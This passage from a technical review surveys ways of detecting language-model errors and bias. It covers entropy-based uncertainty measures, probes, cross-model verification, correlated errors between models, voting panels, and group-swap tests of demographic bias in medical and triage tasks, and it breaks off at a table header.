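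Liu argues that token entropy keeps working because preference training reduces the variety of answers much more than it reduces token entropy. In Zephyr, however, token entropy fell by 34% between pretraining and the finished model, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while the average number of clusters fell by only 14%.

Semantic Energy, the method based on raw token scores that Ma and colleagues tested on unanimous answers, has the formula

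U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

Here n is the total number of samples, and the first sum covers those in the same cluster as the answer being checked. Tᵢ is the number of tokens in sample i, and zᵢₜ is the raw score of its token at position t. A lower U means the answer is less suspect. If raw scores average 20 and all five samples agree, U is −20. If only three of the five agree, it is −12. U therefore falls as more samples agree, but it can still differ between two questions that both have unanimous answers, because their raw scores can differ.

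Over all questions, including those with mixed answers, Ma and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 |

A theoretical weakness of the method is that cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly train a model to give familiar facts higher raw scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores reflect familiarity only through indirect effects of training.

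Token entropy and Semantic Energy are both unlikely to catch a misconception that appears often in the training text, because the model may give the misconception's tokens high probabilities and high raw scores. Both methods are more promising for errors where the model still had a plausible alternative.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling after training. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, build one as follows:

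1. Generate one answer at a low temperature and store the model's internal activations.
2. Draw ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that best divides the entropies into two groups.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict this label from the activations.

Training the probe doesn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong. Once trained, it can predict the entropy before the model starts to answer. Kossen and colleagues compared it with probes trained to predict correctness, using LLaMA 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models. On kinds of question that neither probe had seen in training, the entropy probe's AUROC was 8 to 11 points higher for short answers and 2 to 6 points higher for sentence-length answers. It still did worse than drawing ten samples.

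In the training data, unanimous answers are labeled "low entropy" whether they are right or wrong, so even a perfect probe would miss the same repeated errors as semantic entropy. One result suggests that a probe can predict entropy without detecting anything about truth. On a set of biomedical questions, probes of LLaMA 2 7B predicted entropy very well even from the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because the set contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different meanings. A probe could score well by recognizing that type of question.

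An imperfect probe might avoid some of these errors by chance. Liu cites a 2026 study in which Schuster and colleagues trained a similar predictor. They note that their training target assigns no uncertainty to repeated wrong answers. Their predictor detected errors better than the target did on four of seven models, too few to show that such predictors reliably avoid this problem.

Probes trained on correctness, like those that Tan and colleagues tested, can learn to distinguish repeated errors from correct answers. An entropy probe saves testers from having to label answers and works better on new kinds of question, but its training labels lack the information needed to find repeated errors.

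### False claims that become premises

Suppose a model is writing a biography and gives "Leeds" a 30% chance as the person's birthplace. If it samples "Leeds", it then predicts the next sentence from text that includes that word, so a school in Leeds, which was unlikely before, becomes likely. If the birthplace is wrong, the school is probably wrong too, even though the model may give it a high probability.

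In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for such chains in long answers on 401 topics. Claude searched the web and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Token entropy rose sharply at the start of the first unsupported claim, then fell. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 0.57 nats to 1.39, then settled at 0.63. In the four Qwen3 models tested, half of the rise disappeared in less than one token.

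Averaging token entropy over a long answer would almost completely hide such a spike. A rise of 0.8 nats at one token in a 200-token answer raises the average by only 0.004 nats. A tester should therefore look at the highest token entropies, or at those of the first tokens of each claim.

The next table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim before it was supported. These rates cover only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The last two columns give the average semantic entropy of first and follow-on unsupported claims.

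| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Entropy: first | Entropy: follow-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, because the ratio of the second column to the first rises from 1.08 to 1.71. But for the three larger models, the columns differ by an almost constant 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rises mainly because bigger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one. Snowballing may not explain all of the difference, because neighbouring claims often concern the same subject, and a model that lacks information about someone's birthplace may also lack it about their school.

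Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on claims than on first claims, and follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. This suggests that a false premise hides later errors from resampling, but the scoring method could also explain the difference. Chakrabarti drew 25 complete answers to the original prompt. Software then classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and calculated the entropy of the three shares. If 5 answers contradict a claim and 20 don't mention it, the entropy is 0.50 nats. An invented school that none of the 25 answers mentions gets an entropy of zero, the least suspicious score possible.

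None of the 25 answers had to start from the false birthplace, so the drop may occur only because follow-on claims are more obscure. SelfCheckGPT would flag the school as suspect because no sample supports it.

### Using a stronger model as a reference

Chakrabarti also argues that a hidden risk remains after token entropy has fallen. Measuring this risk requires a stronger reference model that reads the same text. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

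δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

where p is the probability from the model under test and q is the probability from the reference. The average of δ, weighted by p, is the gap between the models. Its variance is what Chakrabarti calls risk.

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. Over tokens sampled from the model, the difference between the model's log probability and the reference's has a mean of 0.37 nats and a variance of 0.43. If the reference also gave 0.9 and 0.1, both would be zero. The model's own entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, so it can't be used to detect the disagreement.

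With Qwen3 14B as the reference for the smaller Qwen3 models, the square root of the risk took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its rise, much longer than token entropy did. When Chakrabarti instead used DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, a much larger model from another family, it took 0.9 to 2.2 tokens. The risk also returned close to its earlier level. In Qwen3 1.7B, with Qwen3 14B as the reference, the square root of the risk settled 6% above its earlier level, while token entropy settled 38% above its own. So the evidence is weak for a lasting risk that the model's own probabilities don't show. The reference can also be wrong, and if both models have learned the same misconception, their disagreement may be close to zero.

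In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used the reference to reduce the risk while the model was writing. This lowered the share of unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. These are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs the stronger model to run alongside the one that is writing.

Another version acted only between an unsupported claim and the next one, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. That result needs to be compared with the effect of a random change to the text, which would also have removed some of those errors because Chakrabarti selected answers in which the second claim was already unsupported. The table above suggests that a random change would have removed about half of them in Qwen3 8B, since half of the claims that follow an unsupported one in that model are supported.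 The experiment prevented 33% to 39%.

A tester can avoid the problem of false premises without a stronger model by checking a long answer claim by claim, as in the biography tests. Each question has to go to the model in a new conversation, without the earlier text, and must not repeat the false claim. If the answer wrongly said that a woman went to school in Leeds, "Which school did she attend?" gives the model a chance to contradict itself, but adding "in Leeds" to the question would put the mistake back into the prompt.

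## Comparing answers with a second model

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample, a tester who doesn't know the capital can ask a second model. If the second model answers "Canberra", at least one model is wrong. If it also answers "Sydney", both may have learned the same misconception. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how accurate the second model is and how often the two models make the same mistakes.

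### Agreement within and between models

SAC3, the rewording method, could also put its questions to a second model. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how much a second model, which they call the verifier, adds to resampling. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw ten answers from the model under test and ten from the verifier, all at a temperature of 1.
2. Have an entailment classifier compare the first model's answers with one another, scoring each pair from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (full entailment). The scores form a ten-by-ten matrix of agreement within the model.
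3. Compare each of the first model's answers with each of the verifier's in the same way. This gives a matrix of agreement between the models.
4. Average each matrix and subtract the result from 1. Call the first result W, for disagreement within the model, and the second B, for disagreement between the models.

Suppose the verifier answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice, and the classifier gives matching answers 1 and all others 0.

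| First model's ten answers | W | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney 10 times | 0 | 0.80 |
| Canberra 10 times | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sydney 6 times, Canberra 4 times | 0.48 | 0.56 |

W is the same for the repeated error and the repeated right answer, but B is much higher for the error. B separates the two only because the verifier is usually right. If the verifier answered "Sydney" ten times, B would be 0 for the repeated error and 1 for the repeated right answer, so the check would flag the right answer instead of the error.

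### The ceiling for resampling

Semantic entropy and several other detectors each turn the first matrix into a single score in a different way. To find out whether a better formula could get much more out of the same matrix, Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network on matrices from answers labelled right or wrong, then tested it on new ones. The network's AUROC estimates the best AUROC that any detector could reach from this information.

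For Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the best existing detector came close to the network on both question sets. The network's performance is only an estimate of the best possible performance, since a different network or more training data might do better. When answers are unanimous, no formula can distinguish right ones from wrong ones, because both produce the same matrix.

Giving the network the second matrix as well clearly raised its AUROC. This happened even when the verifier was weaker than the model under test, as when smaller models checked Llama 3 70B on trivia questions. A simple weighted average did almost as well as the network:

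score = (1 − λ)W + λB

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the tester needs some labelled questions to choose it.

### A cheaper procedure that skips repeated errors

Using a large verifier is expensive. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter one, the check adds about ten times the computation of resampling alone. Xue and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage procedure:

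1. Draw ten answers from the first model and compute W.
2. If W is below a low threshold, accept the answer.
3. If W is above a high threshold, flag the answer.
4. If W is between the two, draw ten answers from the verifier, compute B, and flag the answer if B is above a third threshold.

Tests of the procedure covered 20 pairings of five open models from 2023 and 2024, using three question sets. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC over resampling averaged 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. Getting 95% of that gain required consulting the verifier on 72% to 86.5% of questions, which saved 13.5% to 28% of verifier calls. Consulting it on 40% to 49% of questions was enough for 70% of the gain. With a verifier ten times the size of the first model, the procedure still uses about seven times the computation of resampling, even with a 28% saving.

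Step 2 seriously limits the procedure's ability to catch self-consistent errors. If the first model answers "Sydney" ten times, W is 0 and the procedure accepts the answer without consulting the verifier, even if the verifier would have answered "Canberra" every time. Because the second model checks only answers that already look doubtful, it can't catch the errors that resampling misses.

A tester can fix this by setting the low threshold to zero. Every unanimous answer then goes to the verifier, and the procedure skips the verifier only for widely scattered answers, which it flags anyway. This will save few verifier calls if the first model usually gives unanimous answers. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe also avoids the problem, because it consults the verifier on every answer.

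Another way to save computation is to have the verifier read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) computes the perplexity of the answer using the verifier's token probabilities. If the first model gives the single token "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and the verifier gives it 0.05, the perplexity is 1.01 under the first model and 20 under the verifier. The method needs one pass through the verifier and no labelled answers. On exam questions, trivia and school arithmetic, it detected errors better than uncertainty measures from the first model alone.

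### How often two models accept the same falsehood

False agreement occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate of false agreement as

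FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes. FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. The table shows the results for error rates of 10% and 5%. The last column is the share of the more accurate model's mistakes that the other model exposes by disagreeing.

| Correlation (ρ) | False agreement | Mistakes exposed |
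|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can vary tenfold even when the two models' error rates stay the same, so a tester can't predict from accuracy alone how well one model will check the other.

A more independent verifier isn't always better, because it may also be less accurate. Suppose a tester swaps the model that has a 5% error rate for one that errs on 15% of false claims, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1. False agreement is then 2.6%, slightly higher than before.

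### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
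| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, a few pairs agreed unusually often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

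When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. The study's regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. The predicted rate is 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture adds another 8. Faulty answer keys might explain part of the link with accuracy.

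Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 60%, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. The first is wrong on 200, and the second is also wrong on 80 of those, choosing the same wrong answer on 48. Both are right on 700.

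| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of joint errors that match | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | 48 / 200 | 24% |
| Share of all questions | 48 / 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 48 / 748 | 6.4% |

Kim and colleagues report the first measure. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is closer to the second measure, because its denominator includes questions that the second model answered correctly. Their figure also includes only errors that both models repeat consistently, and their questions allow many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test does. Gorbett and colleagues restate the leaderboard results as shares of all questions, which gives 9.2% for HELM and 17.7% for Hugging Face.

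In this example, the second model is useful but far from sufficient. When the two models agree, the answer is wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 20% for the first model alone. But the second model still agrees with 24% of the first model's errors.

### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

All four measures need an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found that complement pairs can show part of the overlap without one. Their method is:

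1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two statements is true.
2. Ask both models about each statement separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both statements.
4. Divide by the number of pairs.

In each pair counted in step 3, one statement is false and both models have accepted it, so the result is a lower bound on false agreement. The tester doesn't need to know which statement is false.

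Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but without an answer key the tester can prove only 6%, using the pairs where both models contradict themselves. If both models accept only the false statement in the other four pairs, there is no contradiction to reveal the error.

The false agreement rate also has an upper bound, but it is rarely useful. If both models accept the true statement in 85 of the remaining 90 pairs, the tester sees 95 pairs in which the models accept at least one statement in common. Without more information, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

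Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, they asked each model whether a statement was true and measured the probability of a "Yes". They also trained probes on the models' internal activations to make the same judgement. The next table divides the false agreements by type. The first figure in each cell is the share in which both models accepted both statements, which is the type counted in the lower bound, and the second is the share in which both models reversed the pair.

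| Source of the judgement | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 98%, 0% | 74%, 5% | 71%, 4% | 85%, 1% |
| Model's answer, adjusted for saying "Yes" too often | 78%, 1% | 33%, 29% | 30%, 27% | 45%, 17% |
| Probe trained on both statements | 77%, 1% | 5%, 73% | 21%, 47% | 34%, 26% |

The first row makes the lower bound look better than it is, because many models tended to say "Yes" whatever the statement and so often accepted both. For the second row, the researchers raised each model's threshold until it accepted as many statements as its probe did. The lower bound then caught less than half of the false agreements on every set except simple facts.

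At one point, Gorbett and colleagues describe everything the lower bound misses as shared reversals. The table doesn't support this, because the two figures in most cells add up to much less than 100%. In the remaining cases, one model accepts both statements and the other reverses the pair. Checking each model separately reveals the first model's contradiction, but not which statement is false. Only the shared reversals, which are most common in the probes, leave no sign of a problem.

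After the same adjustment, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted on the three harder sets were false, depending on the set and the adjustment. The lower bound alone was enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

These results may not carry over to models that reason before answering. The claims came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that models may share more errors when one judges text that the other wrote. The lower bound also depends on well-formed pairs. If a tester's software writes two statements that are both true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

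### Does a different model family help?

A common precaution is to choose a verifier from a different model family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two types of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
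| False agreement, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a second model from a different family made the models' mistakes less correlated but hardly changed false agreement, which rose slightly with the second type of probe. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed-family pairs. With the first type, it was still about one point lower for mixed-family pairs.

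The benefit is so small because about half of false agreement came from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy. A modest fall in correlation reduces only the other half. Individual pairs of models varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester will learn more by measuring a particular pair on labelled examples than by looking at who made the models.

Accuracy also explains why the probes shared fewer errors than the models' answers. After the adjustment for saying "Yes" too often, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. Most of this difference came from the chance term, which was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes. The correlation term was similar for both, at 4.0% and 3.7%.

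Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the false statements among those that both probes accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on data like its training data but only 0.64 on new datasets, and it did just as well with one model's activations as with both. Using more accurate probes of a single model helped more than adding a second model. These probes were trained only to tell true statements from false ones, but ranking the same statements with them raised the AUROC to 0.90.

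### Voting panels

If one extra model helps a little, a panel of many might seem to help a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main task, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or 2.6.

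The panel of nine judges had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people were divided, so some of these errors are debatable.

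Questions with firmer answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote gave equal weight to much weaker models, including one that scored 57.7%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these shared failures occurred because a few questions depended on documents that the prompt didn't include.

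At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because if 15 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied cases in which every model is wrong, so no vote among them can pick the right answer. All 67 models in the main test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Faulty reference answers or overly strict marking could account for some of these failures. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, where lucky guesses are rarer, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

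Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't reveal how often a whole panel fails. In this invented example, three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and each model is wrong on two:

| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models 1, 2 and 3 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Model 2 | Models 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Model 3 | None |

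In both panels, any two models are wrong together on exactly one question, so the correlation between their errors is zero for every pair. In panel A, every model is wrong on question 1, while in panel B at least one model is right on every question. Yet the majority answer is right on three questions in panel A and only one in panel B. A tester therefore has to measure the accuracy of the majority vote directly.

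Choosing a panel of models for measured diversity can slightly reduce wrong majority answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. On a set of hard exam questions, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. But the diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there, and the improvement came from reaching no majority on 5.5 more questions per 100.

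## Changing a person's group in the prompt

Testing for bias by changing only a person's group is older than language models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the method to a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with names that suggested the applicant's race. Otherwise identical résumés got more replies when the name sounded white.

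With a language model, a group-swap test has five steps:

1. Choose cases in which the group should not affect the answer.
2. Write two versions of each case that differ only in the words that indicate the group, such as "he" and "she" or a first name.
3. Put each version to the model in a new conversation with the same settings.
4. Compare the two answers in each pair.
5. Repeat the test with a change that leaves the group alone, such as a paraphrase, to find out how often answers change anyway.

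Many published tests leave out the fifth step.

### Three measures of change

Here the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. The signed difference is the score for one group minus the score for the other, averaged over all pairs. The score can be the probability of a favourable answer or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

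The third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), is a distance between two sets of answer probabilities. If P and Q are the probabilities for the two versions and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model decides on three loan applications and gives whichever answer is more probable.

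| Application | Probability of approval: man, woman | Flip | Signed difference (woman minus man) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.85 | No | −0.10 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.95 | No | +0.10 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | Yes | −0.04 | 0.001 |

The flip rate counts only the third application, where the probabilities hardly changed. It misses the larger changes in the first two because neither moved the probability across 0.5. JSD picks up those changes but has the same value whether the woman or the man does better. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The signed difference shows the direction, but the differences for the first two applications cancel out in the average. None of these measures detects a bias that affects both versions alike.

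### Equal flip rates with unequal effects

Suppose a tester makes two versions of each of 1,000 loan applications from men. One paraphrases the original, and the other changes the applicant to a woman.

| | Paraphrase | Man changed to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, then refused | 75 | 110 |
| Refused, then approved | 75 | 40 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Net change in approvals | 0 | −70 |

When the gender is swapped, women get 70 fewer approvals than men, while the changes from the paraphrase cancel out. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as the gender swap's 110 to 40 would occur about once in 100 million tests. A tester who compares only the flip rates will miss this difference and conclude that the model is no more sensitive to gender than to wording.

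### Gender swaps compared with paraphrases

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether group swaps change answers more than ordinary rewording does. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, excluding those in which the patient's gender mattered. For each question, they made one version with the gender words swapped and another with one sentence paraphrased, which changed about the same share of tokens.

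The models were two open ones that their developer had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

| Model | Flip rate: gender swap, paraphrase | JSD: gender swap, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9%, 14.1% | 0.101, 0.096 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4%, 6.0% | 0.041, 0.032 |

For the smaller model, the swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrase about 130, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points, so the data don't rule out an extra effect of gender of up to about 3 points. For the larger model, the swap had a slightly larger effect than the paraphrase, and the difference was statistically significant on both measures (p = 0.04 for flips and 0.02 for JSD). The often-quoted figures of 14.9% and 14.1% describe only the smaller model. These results also don't show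 whether the changes favoured men or women, because a switch from one diagnosis to another has no obvious direction.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a 2025 collection of patient descriptions created by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. For 100 cases, Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language (exclamations and words such as "really").

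There were 120 tests, covering five measures of change for each combination of edit, question and model. After correcting for multiple testing, only five tests showed a larger effect than a matched paraphrase. All five were for colourful language in the 8B model. On the home-care question, colourful language raised that model's flip rate by 17 points more than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect in any test.

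The 120 tests are less informative than their number suggests, because five measures of the same answers overlap heavily. With 100 cases, the tests could also have missed modest effects. The 8B model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so the flip rate on that question provides little information.

To check that the procedure can find a strong effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, far more than a paraphrase did.

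### Why the paraphrase has to match the size of the edit

Larger edits change more answers even when the meaning stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers to the home-care question when paraphrases of the MedPerturb cases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. A tester could therefore miss a real bias by comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite, or find a bias that isn't there by comparing a long edit with a tiny paraphrase.

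Yang and colleagues demonstrated the second mistake by comparing the edits with a fixed opening sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Both style edits seemed to have strong effects compared with this short addition, but most of those effects disappeared when the comparison was with paraphrases of similar length. The gender edits had no significant effect in either comparison.

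For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended size. The style edits were harder to match because they typically rewrote more than half of the text, and most of their paraphrases fell short, some well short. The effect of colourful language may therefore be slightly overstated. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning can instead hide a real bias by raising the baseline.

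### A small bias in one direction

The same procedure did find gender bias in a task where people would expect it. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B and 32B, two open models from 2025, 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession, then swapped the gender words. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, an effect far too consistent to be chance.

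The swap's flip rate was only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than a paraphrase's. Most biographies made the profession obvious, so the log-odds were usually far from zero, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. A shift of 0.5 therefore rarely changes the answer. In a borderline case, however, it would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The bias is real, but it would change few decisions on biographies like these and more on ambiguous ones.

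DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as scholarships and kidney transplants. Yang and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with 14 changes to the person's race, gender or age. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. This result is less convincing as evidence of bias because none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase in either model.

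This shows only that race changed the answers by no more than rewording did. All the tests compared the size of the changes without checking whether they favoured one group, so they could have missed a bias like the 110-to-40 split. Yang and colleagues did not use their directional test here because each change compared one profile with a fixed reference instead of swapping in both directions. A tester could still check whether race moved the answer the same way in most of the 70 scenarios.

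The third re-analysis used 50 descriptions of patients in pain and GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender, five showed significant differences in how often the model refused treatment, and three of the five put Asian men at a disadvantage. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the cause, but the analysis did not test whether the two effects differed in size. A separate directional test found no significant racial bias in Qwen3 8B or 32B.

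### Answers that change without any edit

As the tests with reordered options showed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The amount of change between identical runs is called the noise floor. Swapping the group has to change the answers by more than this before the result is evidence that the group affected them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured this floor in a study of synthetic survey respondents. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees. Each model answered 68 questions about work as if it were that employee. It then answered again after they changed only the person's gender, education or managerial role. For each group of questions, they calculated

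d = (average change) / (standard deviation of the changes)

Repeating the questionnaire with identical profiles gave an average absolute d of about 0.09, which is close to what chance would produce. With 100 respondents and no real effect, d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its average absolute value is about 0.08.

Gender swaps gave an average d of 0.17. Seven models stayed below the noise floor, and 20 exceeded 0.15. But the changes were small, only 0.06 of the standard deviation among real employees, and part of that is probably noise. A model that raises every answer by the same tiny amount can have a large d, because the changes hardly vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d for gender, 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 of the human standard deviation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend that bias tests report changes in human standard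 deviations.

An edit to a prompt can change a model's answers more than rerunning the prompt would, but no more than paraphrasing it would. In the MedPerturb tests, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and found more change than rerunning would explain in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Two of these were gender swaps in the 70B model. In 12 of the 14, including both gender swaps, the edit changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

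### Emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) ran a much larger test of how urgently models rate emergency patients. Young and Matthews used records from a Boston hospital to write 9,346 pairs of short patient descriptions. Each description gave the patient's name, age, gender, symptoms, vital signs, history and medications. The records contained no names, so the researchers invented first names to match each patient's race and gender. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", and everything else stayed the same. Five models rated each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) at temperature zero.

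The ratio in the next table is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did. The net tilt is the difference between those two numbers as a share of all pairs, and is calculated from the flip rate and the ratio. For the last column, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender.

| Model | Flip rate | Women-to-men ratio (95% confidence interval) | Net tilt against women | Flip rate with identity removed |
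|---|---|---|---|---|
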